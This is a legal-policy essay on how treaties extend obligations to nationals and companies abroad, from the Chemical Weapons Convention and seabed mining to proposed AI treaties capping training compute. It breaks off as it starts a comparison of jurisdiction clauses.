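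It is unclear whether the Mine Ban Treaty's phrase "under its jurisdiction or control" covers a state's nationals abroad. A state has authority to legislate for its nationals wherever they are, and in that sense they are always under its jurisdiction. The treaty also mentions persons separately from territory, and the word "persons" would add little if the drafters had meant only people on a party's territory.

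On the other hand, treaties often use "jurisdiction" for the places and people a state governs, which mostly excludes nationals living in another country. The Mine Ban Treaty's drafters could also have copied the explicit clause on nationals from the Chemical Weapons Convention, then only four years old, but did not. Neither argument seems decisive. A government that wants to cover its nationals abroad can rely on the treaty's wording, while one that applies its law only at home can claim in good faith to comply.

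The difference matters most when the host state permits the activity. Suppose state A has joined the nuclear weapons prohibition treaty, and a physicist from A takes a job designing warheads in a nuclear-armed state. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the work is lawful there. A clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would require A to have a law allowing its courts to try the physicist. Under Article 5 of the prohibition treaty, A can argue that the physicist is outside its jurisdiction and control, and other parties would struggle to prove it wrong.

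Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention is looser still. It calls for "any necessary measures" but does not mention criminal penalties, and it refers to persons only by implication. The United States covers its nationals abroad anyway, under its biological weapons statute of 1989, but the convention has no equivalent of the OPCW to press other parties to do the same. According to CBW Events, the working group on strengthening the 54-year-old convention met in Geneva in August 2026, and national implementation was one of its seven assigned topics.

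The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the clause on nationals closest to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators drafted both treaties in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and probably reused the wording. But the later clause only requires a state to "prohibit" its nationals from carrying out nuclear explosions, so a party could arguably comply with a ban that carries no criminal penalty. The treaty has never entered into force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not.

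### The American statute

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and passed a law to implement it in October 1998. Section 229 of title 18 of the federal code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. The maximum penalty is life in prison, or death if the crime kills someone.

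The statute gives American courts jurisdiction over acts in the United States and acts abroad by "a national of the United States", as the convention requires. Although the convention does not require it, the statute also covers acts against Americans abroad and acts against property that the federal government owns, leases or uses anywhere in the world.

An American chemist who makes nerve agent in D therefore commits a federal crime, whatever D's law provides and whether or not the chemist used American banks or telephones. The position of an American company is less clear. The statute bans "any person", including corporations, from having chemical weapons, but for acts abroad it requires a "national". It borrows the definition of that word from immigration law, which covers citizens and others who owe permanent allegiance to the United States. Congress evidently knew how to cover companies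 abroad, because it did so in the foreign bribery amendments within three weeks of this statute, but the convention did not require it here.

The statute closely follows the treaty's broad definitions, which led to a dispute over its scope in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, had spread irritant chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of a former friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229 because she had used toxic chemicals for a purpose the convention does not permit. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover such a local crime, which Pennsylvania could punish.

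Bond had also asked the justices to limit *Missouri v. Holland*, the 1920 decision on Congress's power to carry out treaties. The majority avoided the question. Three other justices thought that the statute did cover Bond's conduct and that the treaty could not give Congress power over it.

The judgment probably matters less for Americans abroad. The majority worried that federal prosecutors would take over cases that belong to the individual states, and no American state is responsible for policing a laboratory in D. But the case illustrates UNODC's warning about corruption laws, because words written to stop armies from using poison gas may cover far more than the legislature intended once they appear in a criminal code.

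### How many parties have such a law

As of 31 July 2025, 132 of the convention's 193 parties (68%) had fully extended their penal law to nationals abroad, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Another nine (5%) had done so in part. By comparison, 150 parties (78%) had full penalties for chemical weapons offences. Twenty-seven (14%) had no legislation or had reported none.

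At least 18 states therefore punish these offences in full at home but do not fully cover their nationals' conduct abroad. Excluding the 27 parties with no legislation, about 25 have passed some law to carry out the convention but have not applied it to nationals abroad at all. These states may need to add only one sentence, like the line in the 1996 model law under which the article "extends to acts or omissions by a national" outside the territory.

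In 1998, only 40 of 119 parties had told the OPCW anything about their laws. The later, much higher counts come from the OPCW's 2014 letter to the United Nations, its *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) and its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

| Date | Parties whose penal law fully covers nationals abroad | Share of all parties |
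|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 18 | 15% |
| April 2011 | 114 | 61% |
| April 2014 | 121 | 64% |
| July 2019 | 126 | 65% |
| July 2024 | 131 | 68% |
| July 2025 | 132 | 68% |

The parties changed the reporting criteria in 2013, so earlier and later figures are only roughly comparable. Still, most of the growth clearly came before 2011. Since 2014 the number has risen by about one a year.

By March 2026 the number of parties without legislation had fallen from 27 to 26, and the number whose laws cover all of the OPCW's "initial measures" had risen from 130 to 131. These measures are the minimum every party needs, including penalties and their extension to nationals abroad. The Marshall Islands probably accounts for both changes. It had no such law in July 2025, when the OPCW hosted a delegation that included three Marshallese members of parliament, and it passed one that September.

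### What the reporting has achieved

The OPCW compiles its table mainly from what governments tell it. In March 2025 it sent every party a diplomatic note asking for an update, and 136 replied. For the others, it generally kept the entry from earlier years. Its legal staff follow up on answers that conflict with previous ones and review laws when a government asks them to. Some governments told the OPCW that they had no full overview of their own laws on the subject.

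The entries can therefore be wrong in either direction. The 2019 table left China's box for nationals abroad blank, although China's criminal code had applied to its citizens' crimes abroad since at least 1997. The 2025 table leaves the same box blank for Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Cook Islands, but the OPCW's overview lists both as having all the initial measures. A few such errors would not change the general picture, but they are large compared with an annual increase of one.

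Even so, the reports have been useful. They identify which rules each party lacks, so the OPCW can send each government comments on its draft bill instead of general reminders. Between 2013 and 2025, the number of parties with no legislation fell from 47 to 27. It is hard to tell how much of this the reporting caused, because the UN Security Council had also required all states, in Resolution 1540 of 2004, to ban private groups and individuals from making or acquiring chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

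Reporting has been least effective with the governments that most need it. Only nine of the 27 parties without legislation answered the 2025 request. Nearly all 27 have at some point told the OPCW that they had a draft law, but some drafts have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and are starting again. The OPCW gives mostly mundane reasons, such as elections, staff turnover, a shortage of legal drafters and more urgent business. All 23 parties in Eastern Europe have the full set of initial measures, compared with 25 of 52 in Africa. Help with drafting is likely to achieve more than criticism for most of the states that are behind.

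The table also contains no information about investigations or trials. In its 2014 letter, the OPCW described two sets of prosecutions over chemical weapons in which states tried their own nationals. Dutch courts convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of aiding war crimes by knowingly supplying chemicals that Saddam Hussein's government used to make poison gas. An Iraqi tribunal charged six defendants with genocide and other crimes over the Anfal campaign against the Kurds in 1988. The events in both cases predated the convention, so prosecutors had to use other offences instead of laws implementing it.

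A clause on nationals is meant to reach people like Van Anraat, who never fire a weapon themselves but supply a foreign government that has no wish to prosecute them. The convention now requires the Netherlands to be able to charge such a person even if the customer's country never joined it.

A more demanding system would have governments check each other's laws. In 1998 the OPCW pointed to a World Trade Organization review in which national experts had spent two years examining each other's intellectual property laws. The review had exposed defects in existing statutes and made governments more careful with new ones. The parties to the Convention against Corruption later adopted a similar review, which found restrictive conditions that a single mark in the OPCW's table would not show.

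## Duties to supervise nationals abroad without criminal law

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to extend their criminal law to nationals who break its ban abroad. Treaties on outer space, the deep seabed and fishing rely more on supervision. They oblige a state to authorise, monitor or control what its nationals do beyond its borders, and mostly let it decide whether a breach is a crime.

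### Licensing space companies

Under Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967, each party bears "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

A state is not normally responsible for what private people do, only for its own failure to control them. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is commonly read as making states responsible for the private conduct itself. Under this reading, if a company from state A harmfully contaminates the Moon, which the treaty requires states to avoid, A has breached the treaty even if its regulator did everything it reasonably could. The text supports this reading because it makes states responsible for national activities and, separately, for assuring that those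 activities comply with the treaty. A different article makes states that launch an object, or have one launched, liable for damage it causes to other parties.

The treaty is much vaguer about which state must supervise. It defines neither "national activities" nor "the appropriate State Party". If a company organised in A belongs to investors from C and launches from D, any of the three could be the appropriate state, and each could argue that the duty falls on the other two.

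National licensing laws have to specify which launches need approval. The US Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries* requires anyone who launches a rocket from the United States to have a licence or permit. For launches elsewhere, the requirement depends on who is launching and from where.

| Who launches | From a foreign country | From outside any country's territory, such as the high seas |
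|---|---|---|
| An American citizen, or a company organised under American law | Needs American approval | Needs American approval |
| A foreign company that Americans control | Needs it only if the host country has agreed to American jurisdiction | Needs it unless the United States has agreed that a foreign country has jurisdiction |

American launch law applies to foreign subsidiaries on the high seas unless the United States cedes jurisdiction, but in another country it applies only if that country agrees. Companies organised in the United States need American approval even when they launch from a country that would rather regulate them alone.

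The regulator normally has 180 days to decide on a licence application. It can impose conditions, including on-site checks that the launch matches the application, and it must find out whether the cargo has the approvals it needs. If the cargo needs none, the regulator can still stop the launch to protect public safety or national security. The US Code's *Enforcement and penalty* makes it unlawful to break any term of a licence, so the government can act before an accident happens.

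These rules cover launches and returns to Earth, but not what a satellite does in between. They also don't seem to cover an American company that buys space on a foreign operator's rocket, since the company isn't doing the launching. The United States needs other laws to supervise those activities, as Article VI requires.

### Sponsoring deep-sea miners

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A private company needs a contract with the Authority, and it can get one only if a state sponsors it. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained the obligations of sponsoring states in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

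A company must have the sponsorship of its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. A mining company organised in state B but controlled by investors from state C therefore needs sponsorship from both states for as long as it holds the contract. Neither state is obliged to sponsor it. The chamber reasoned that nationality and control were not enough to secure compliance, so the convention also requires each state to deliberately decide to sponsor the company.

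A state that has agreed to sponsor a company has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the convention and its contract. The chamber called this a duty of due diligence, meaning an obligation "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost". The state does not guarantee the result, and a breach by the company is not automatically a breach by the state. The chamber presented this as a compromise, since it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company but unsatisfactory to treat private conduct as no concern of the state's.

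To meet a duty of best efforts, the sponsoring state must at a minimum pass laws and regulations and take administrative measures, and keep them in force for as long as the contract lasts. These may include ways of actively supervising the company. A private agreement between the state and the company is not enough, because other states could not rely on it and might never see it. Sponsoring states also have some duties of their own, such as making compensation for pollution available through their legal systems.

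Beyond that minimum, the diligence required of a sponsoring state increases with the risk of the activity, so the state must do more about commercial mining than about exploration. Measures that were adequate when a state adopted them can become inadequate as scientific knowledge improves, so the state must keep them under review. It must also respond to "plausible indications of potential risks" before the science is settled.

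A criminal statute could hardly use a moving standard, since defendants need to know in advance what is forbidden. Such a standard is an advantage for a technology that changes quickly, but governments can disagree in good faith about whether a sponsor has done enough.

The chamber also held that the general duties are the same for rich and poor sponsors. It warned that otherwise companies from developed countries might set up in developing ones to get lighter regulation, and sponsors "of convenience" would spread. It accepted that how states apply precaution may vary somewhat with their scientific and technical capability.

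A sponsoring state is liable only if the claimant shows that the state failed in its own duties and that this failure caused damage. If two states sponsored the company, the claimant can normally recover the full amount from either. If the sponsor was diligent and the company cannot pay in full, nobody has to cover the rest, and the chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund for such cases. Causation looks hardest to prove, because the claimant would have to show that better supervision would have prevented the damage, and much of the evidence is likely to be in the sponsor's files.

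The arrangement assumes that miners need the Authority's permission. The United States has not joined the convention and issues its own licences under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied for an American exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit for international waters. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a decision by mid-December 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that the Center and another conservation group sued in September over the government's certification of the exploration application, arguing that officials had withheld the relevant documents from the public. *A Vancouver Company's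 Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) describes the American policy as a way for companies to bypass UN protections.

American regulators would still supervise the company, because the American statute is also a licensing law, but they would owe nothing to the Authority. Canada has joined the convention, and Article 139 mentions companies that parties' nationals "effectively" control, so one could argue that Canada must keep a Canadian-controlled miner within the rules. The 2011 opinion makes that argument harder, because the chamber read Article 139 as addressing only sponsoring states, on the ground that companies can mine only if a party sponsors them. An American permit would undercut that assumption, and a state that had never sponsored the company could say that it fell outside the article.

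### Controlling the owners and crews of foreign fishing boats

On the high seas, a ship is mainly the responsibility of its flag state, the country where it is registered. An owner can choose to register a trawler in a foreign country because that country rarely checks what its ships do. Fisheries bodies have responded by also giving duties to the home states of the people who own or run the ships.

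The commission that manages fishing around Antarctica (CCAMLR) has one of the more detailed rules. Its *Conservation Measure 10-08* (2017) requires members to verify whether their nationals, or other people and companies subject to their jurisdiction, take part in, support or profit from illegal fishing. The measure lists owners, operators, insurers and financial service providers as examples. Members must take "appropriate action" on the cases they confirm, which may include taking away the profits, and report what they have done.

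These duties are "subject to, and in accordance with, their applicable laws and regulations". A member whose law gives it no power over a national on a foreign ship can therefore say that it had no appropriate action to take. A suppression convention, by contrast, obliges the state to pass the missing law, so Senegal could not use this excuse in the Habré case.

A 2009 treaty on fishing in the South Pacific sets stricter procedural requirements. Members must immediately investigate alleged violations by their nationals, or by ships their nationals own or control, and report the outcome, but this duty too applies only "to the greatest extent possible". CCAMLR's measure sets no penalty for members that fail to comply, so other members are left to complain under the general rules on state responsibility.

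It is unsettled whether home states have a similar duty outside such agreements. In 2015 ITLOS advised that flag states must exercise due diligence over their ships in other countries' fishing zones, but it did not address the duties of the states where the owners live. New Zealand had argued there that an operator's home state shares responsibility when the operator deliberately chooses a lax flag state. *IUU Fishing and the Obligations of Vessel Owner States* (2025), a book about West Africa, finds support for such a duty in several sources, including European and American practice. The UN General Assembly has also urged states to control nationals who are the real owners of such ships, though its resolutions are not binding.

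The European Union has relatively good records on what states have done. A 2008 regulation bars EU nationals from engaging in or supporting illegal fishing, wherever the ship is registered. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) found that member states' laws did not uniformly reflect these duties. From 2017 to 2021, member states identified 51 cases, or about ten a year across the EU, sanctioned 47 nationals and refused public funds to 79. The Commission also counts 96 cases in which governments identified nationals with each other's help, but does not explain how that total relates to the 51.

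The low numbers probably mean that governments were not finding the Europeans involved, although they could also mean that few were involved. According to IUU Watch (2024), most member states had no adequate means of identifying nationals who own foreign vessels. Oceana's *Beyond the Flag* (2025) reports that most countries worldwide do not track such ownership at all. Both groups campaign for disclosure, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the European Commission also lists better procedures for identifying nationals among the work still to do.

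Oceana's *Hidden owners, hidden crimes* (2026) describes how owners make themselves harder to trace through shell companies, layers of ownership, joint ventures and frequent changes of a ship's name and flag. The OECD notes that many countries have a legal framework for identifying who ultimately controls a vessel but report practical difficulties in using it. The European Commission has met growing resistance to openness about ownership in regional fisheries bodies, which mostly decide by consensus.

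Since January 2024, EU nationals have also been barred from owning, operating or managing fishing vessels that fly the flag of a country the EU has listed as uncooperative. This rule is simpler because an authority needs to prove only who owns, operates or manages the vessel and which flag it flies. It still has to find those people, but it does not have to reconstruct an illegal catch on the other side of the world.

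### Compared with criminal clauses

| | Criminal clause on nationals | Duty to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| When the state usually acts | After the offence | Before the activity starts and while it continues |
| What it must prove against the person or company | Every element of the crime, often including intent | Often only that they lacked a licence or broke its terms |
| Companies | Often unclear, sometimes left out | Can be licensed or sponsored directly |
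| Conduct in a host state | The law can apply, but police need the host's consent | A licence can apply, but inspectors need the host's consent |

A state may need to add only one sentence to its penal code to cover nationals abroad, while a licensing system needs technical staff, inspectors and a budget. Once that system is in place, supervision is faster than criminal law because a regulator can refuse or stop an activity before it does any harm.

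The lighter burden of proof also helps only if the regulator knows who is acting. Seabed miners identify themselves because they want exclusive rights to a site, and rockets are hard to launch in secret. People who fish illegally have no reason to apply for anything, which probably explains much of the EU's small tally. Criminal law is still necessary for those who stay hidden, and most licensing laws need some penalty for operating without a licence.

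In relations between states, criminal clauses work better than supervision duties. Outsiders can more easily check whether a penal code covers nationals abroad than whether a government has made its "best possible efforts". Supervision duties also don't normally come with a duty to extradite or prosecute, so a company director who ignores an order and moves abroad may be beyond the regulator's reach.

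Supervision suits companies better than criminal law does, because a regulator can license the company itself and does not have to find a guilty employee of the right nationality. The seabed rule on effective control also covers a subsidiary that a parent sets up in a convenient country, because the parent's home state has to agree as well. The rule at least provides a test for control, though governments may dispute who controls a particular company.

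The main limit on borrowing from these regimes is geographical. Space, the deep seabed and the high seas lie outside every state's territory, so a home state that regulates its nationals there does not override a local government. A data centre abroad is in a host state's territory and subject to its laws. The home state can require its company to hold a licence for what it does there and can fine the company at home, but it needs the host's consent to send inspectors or switch off the machines. The host may have chosen to allow the activity, and it could forbid the company to give the home state information, leaving the company with contradictory orders.

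The American launch law partly avoids this clash by letting the host country regulate foreign subsidiaries unless the host agrees otherwise. But a company could then escape its home state's rules by working through a subsidiary in a permissive country.

A home state can also help enforce the host state's own rules. The United States bans imports of fish caught in breach of another country's law. In 2017 an American court sentenced Arnold Bengis to 57 months in prison over lobster caught illegally in South African waters, and the United States passed much of the money it recovered to South Africa. South Africa had no reason to object, because the prosecution upheld its own fishing rules. This approach cannot help when the host state has no rule against the conduct, such as when a company runs a data centre in a country that permits what it is doing there.

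## What AI treaty texts say about conduct abroad

The first international treaty on AI does not expressly require states to control what their nationals or companies do in other countries. Two detailed drafts for a stricter treaty don't either, although both would ban large training runs. Their reach abroad depends mostly on the meaning of "jurisdiction", which neither draft defines.

Suppose a company organised in state A wants to train a large model in state D, which has joined no AI treaty. Some of the engineers it sends there are A's nationals.

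### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement.

Article 3 requires parties to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private bodies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, it requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose and to declare how it intends to do so. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) adds that this does not necessarily require legislation and that parties may use voluntary measures. A could therefore try to meet its duty towards the company with an industry code of conduct.

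The convention would not normally cover the training run, whether it took place in D or in A. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. According to the explanatory report, if developers later release a system, its design and development should in principle comply too, but the release would come after the training had ended.

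The convention defines no offences and has no jurisdiction clause or extradition rules. Its closest equivalents are duties to provide remedies for human rights violations, set up an oversight body, and assess whether certain uses of AI need a ban or moratorium. Article 32 lets a party specify the territories to which the convention applies. Ukraine, for example, has excluded the areas under Russian occupation. But specifying territories does not settle whether a party's duties also cover its nationals elsewhere.

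The case for applying the convention abroad is stronger for public authorities, because their duty is not expressly limited to any place. If A's embassy in D used AI to screen visa applicants, A could hardly argue that the embassy was not a public authority. The explanatory report states that the convention creates no new human rights obligations, so the convention's reach here probably depends on how far A's existing human rights treaties apply abroad.

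Three signatories have declared how they will treat private actors. The European Union will apply the convention's principles, through its AI Act, to those "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Coverage therefore depends on where a system is marketed or used, so the declaration covers an American company that sells a model in France, but not a French company that trains a model in D and sells it only there. Norway will apply the principles "to activities of private actors", with no geographic limit. Those words could cover a Norwegian company in D, though nothing suggests that the government had such a case in mind. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

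The convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026, and a later Council of Europe (2026) notice listed 21 signatories after Albania signed in June. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed only the EU's ratification. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. It cannot take effect before February 2027 because at least three months must pass after the fifth ratification.

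### Miotti's draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a much stricter treaty. Parties would have to prohibit AI systems that take more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a training run) to develop, and regulate those that take more than 10^21. They would also have to ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the computation used.

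Under the main ban, each party "undertakes to prohibit" the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the higher threshold. The ban does not specify whose conduct the party must prohibit, or where. Read literally, it would require A to pass a law for everyone on earth. International law does not allow that, so the duty must have some unwritten limit. It could cover only conduct in A's territory, or the conduct of everyone for whom A may legislate, including its nationals and companies in D.

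Only Article XI(3) links developers to a particular state. Each party accepts responsibility for regulating developers "who are engaging, under said State Party's jurisdiction," in activities that could threaten national or global security. The activity itself has to be under A's jurisdiction, so it is not enough that the developer comes from A. This favours the territorial reading, but only weakly, because Article XI deals with national rules that go beyond the treaty.

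The definition of "whistleblower" is also territorial. It covers a person who reports dangerous AI development to the state "within whose borders" it takes place, or to a trusted international agency. It would not cover one of A's engineers in D who reported the training run to A's government, even though that may be the only government inclined to act on the report.

Even on the territorial reading, the draft would require A to ban the possession and use of the finished model at home, so the company could not bring it back or sell access to it there. But it could still serve customers in other countries that had not joined the treaty.

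### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

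The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would face no controls. Parties would also have to place any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored facility.

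Suppose the company's run in D uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. Scher and colleagues give about the same figure for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 1,600 could finish the company's run in about five weeks. At the 2025 prices they cite, 1,600 H100s would cost around $50 million, and the company could rent them instead.

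The draft's main duties use several different phrases for what a party must control.

| Article | What the party must control |
|---|---|
| I | Development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions" |
| IV(1) | Training runs above the thresholds by "any entity within its jurisdiction" |
| V(1) | Large chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" |
| VIII(3) | Prohibited research by "any entity within its jurisdiction" |
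| VIII(4) | Its own assistance to prohibited research |
| IX(1) | Restricted research by "domestic researchers and organizations" |

Neither the fifteen articles nor the commentary expressly requires a party to control its nationals or companies abroad. Article II defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction".

### Two readings of "within its jurisdiction"

The phrase "within its jurisdiction" is as ambiguous as the Mine Ban Treaty's "jurisdiction or control". If it means "on its territory", A must stop oversized training runs only on its own soil, and since D has not joined the agreement, no state would have a legal duty to stop the company. If it also covers A's nationals and companies abroad, A would have to forbid the run in D.

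The choice also affects smaller runs. If the company wanted to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP in D, the wider reading would require A to report the run in advance and get the inspectors' approval. The inspectors must be physically present at the facility, and D could refuse to admit them. If it did, the company could not lawfully go ahead, even though the same run might be approved in A.

Much of the draft's wording supports the territorial reading. Article V uses "jurisdiction" for the place where chips are, and an appendix describes the same task as finding all clusters within a country's "borders". The word also plainly means a place in the commentary on Article VIII, which gives the example of a company "in one jurisdiction" that hires an employee "in a second".

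Supporters of the wider reading can point to Article I, which covers development within "borders and jurisdictions". The word "jurisdictions" would seem redundant if it meant the same as "borders". But Article I also refers to "non-Party states and jurisdictions", where the word seems to mean places not generally recognised as states, such as Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and whose position the commentary discusses at length. In "borders and jurisdictions", the word could also cover military bases and ships.

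The purpose of the agreement is a stronger argument for the wider reading. Scher and colleagues write that nobody anywhere can be allowed to create superintelligence even once. A rule that let A's companies do in D what they may not do at home would defeat that purpose. The wider reading would also cover companies, because the draft refers to any "entity". By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause on nationals covers only natural persons.

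On balance, the territorial reading fits the wording better, though the wider one fits the purpose. A government that wanted to protect its companies' business abroad could defend the territorial reading in good faith. Other parties could complain to the Executive Council, but its first members would be the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus. If China complained about an American company's training run in D, the United States could apparently block a finding against itself.

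The omission of nationals was probably not deliberate. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on superintelligence, has nearly the same wording on jurisdiction. It says that its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and expect governments to redraft the text with experts. The commentary by Scher and colleagues cites the 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for controlling private industry, but does not mention that this law covers Americans abroad.

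### Assistance and penalties

Article VIII(4) comes closest to dealing with cross-border work. Parties "must not assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", for example by funding, hosting or teaching it, or by providing chips. According to the commentary, the list is meant for cases in which a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would be responsible for stopping the part that takes place within its borders.

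The article does not quite achieve this. It binds the parties themselves, so A's government may not fund banned research in D, but nothing in the paragraph obliges A to stop a private company from doing so, although the commentary assumes that it does. The paragraph also covers only research, so it would not cover a very large training run that uses known methods. Even if negotiators fixed both problems, A could not use the rule to stop a company that had moved its money, staff and computing to D, because no part of the work would remain in A.

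Article IX requires each party to have an agency that can penalise "domestic researchers and organizations" for restricted research. "Domestic" could mean those who work in the country or those who come from it. The same article suggests monitoring the employment of people who used to do such research. This would make little sense if the monitoring stopped when they took a job abroad, which gives some support to the second meaning.

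Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Their home states could keep track of such a small group, and D could easily recruit them.

The draft's criminal provisions have other gaps. Article IV requires parties to "ban and prohibit" oversized training runs but does not expressly require a penalty, and Article IX's duty to penalise covers only research. The draft contains no duty to extradite or prosecute, so an engineer who broke one party's law could avoid both by moving to another. It also does not require prosecutors to consult each other, although the parties could use its general dispute procedure.

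A footnote suggests that parties might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. This would be a large step, because the International Law Commission's draft on such crimes would oblige states to establish jurisdiction over crimes their nationals commit abroad. But the footnote refers to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor China has joined.

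### Controlling chips instead of people

Under the draft, the coalition would try to prevent training in non-party states mainly by keeping AI chips out of them. Article VI would require it to track new chips from the factory onwards and normally block their sale to a state like D. Customers in D could still rent computing power in a party's territory, where inspectors could monitor how the chips are used.

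If this worked, A's company would have nowhere in D to train its model, and a clause on nationals would add little. But D may already have chips when the agreement takes effect, and smugglers may bring in more. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000. The company's cluster of 1,600 is close to the smaller figure. Its employees, bankers and suppliers in A might know about the cluster long before a satellite detected it, and A's police could question them without D's consent.

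If other measures fail to stop a project, Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor, whether or not the state concerned has joined. Parties should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, they could sabotage the data centre in D or destroy it by military force. The draft permits an attack on D's territory but leaves it unclear whether A must even fine the company that ran the project. Prosecution in A would be far less dangerous and would not infringe D's sovereignty.

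Article X gives informants more protection than Miotti's draft does. It covers people who report violations to the coalition or to any party, so an engineer in D could report the company to A. Parties must also offer such people and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. D has not joined, so it would have no duty to protect the engineer, but the engineer could leave and seek protection in a state that has.

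### National rules that already cover AI work abroad

The United States already regulates some of what its nationals do abroad with AI and the chips it runs on.

In October 2022, the US Department of Commerce began requiring "US persons" to obtain a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips at certain plants in China. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under American law, as well as anyone in the United States. An American engineer at such a plant needed a licence even if every machine and design there was foreign. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making equipment, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A year later the department exempted most Americans working for companies headquartered in the United States or allied countries, which reduced the burden on employers like ASML.

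In May 2025 the department issued guidance warning that US persons may need a licence to support the training of an AI model for a company headquartered in China if they know the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 combines nationality with a computing threshold, as an AI treaty might. It bars US persons from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires them to report certain investments when the systems are trained with more than 10^23. An American parent company must also take "all reasonable steps" to prevent a foreign company it controls from making an investment that the rule would bar the parent from making. The duty falls on the parent, so the United States does not have to claim direct power over a company organised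 in another country. In December 2025 Congress gave restrictions of this kind a statutory basis.

These rules show that a government can define AI-related conduct precisely enough to regulate its nationals abroad. But they are meant to keep American skills and money from helping a rival, and whether they apply depends on who receives the help. If state A were the United States, neither the licensing rule on chip plants nor the investment rule would stop its company from training its own model in D, whatever the model's size.

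British law on child abuse images is closer to a suppression convention, because it punishes the conduct itself. Under section 72 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, courts in England and Wales can try British nationals for listed offences committed abroad against children, even if the act was legal there. The list includes making indecent images of children, which covers computer-generated images that look like photographs. These courts can therefore try a British national who uses AI to make such images abroad.

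The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, added a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. A developer who builds such a tool abroad but never makes an image with it can be prosecuted under section 72 only if the list also includes the new offence.

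## Drafting a jurisdiction clause for AI developers

In a hypothetical case, states A, B and C have joined a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. State N has not joined and allows such runs. A company organised in A has its subsidiary in N carry out a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP on computers there. The company's directors decide on the run at a meeting in N, so nothing happens on A's territory. The lead engineer, a national of B, works for the subsidiary and directs the run over the internet from an apartment in C. The run would take about three weeks on 1,600 Nvidia H100 chips at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for them.

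### The case under four existing treaties

Negotiators could copy the jurisdiction clause from an existing treaty. The table shows how four such clauses would apply to the run. "May" marks a state that has a recognised link to the defendant but no duty to establish jurisdiction on that basis. "Need not" marks a state that has neither a duty nor a settled link.

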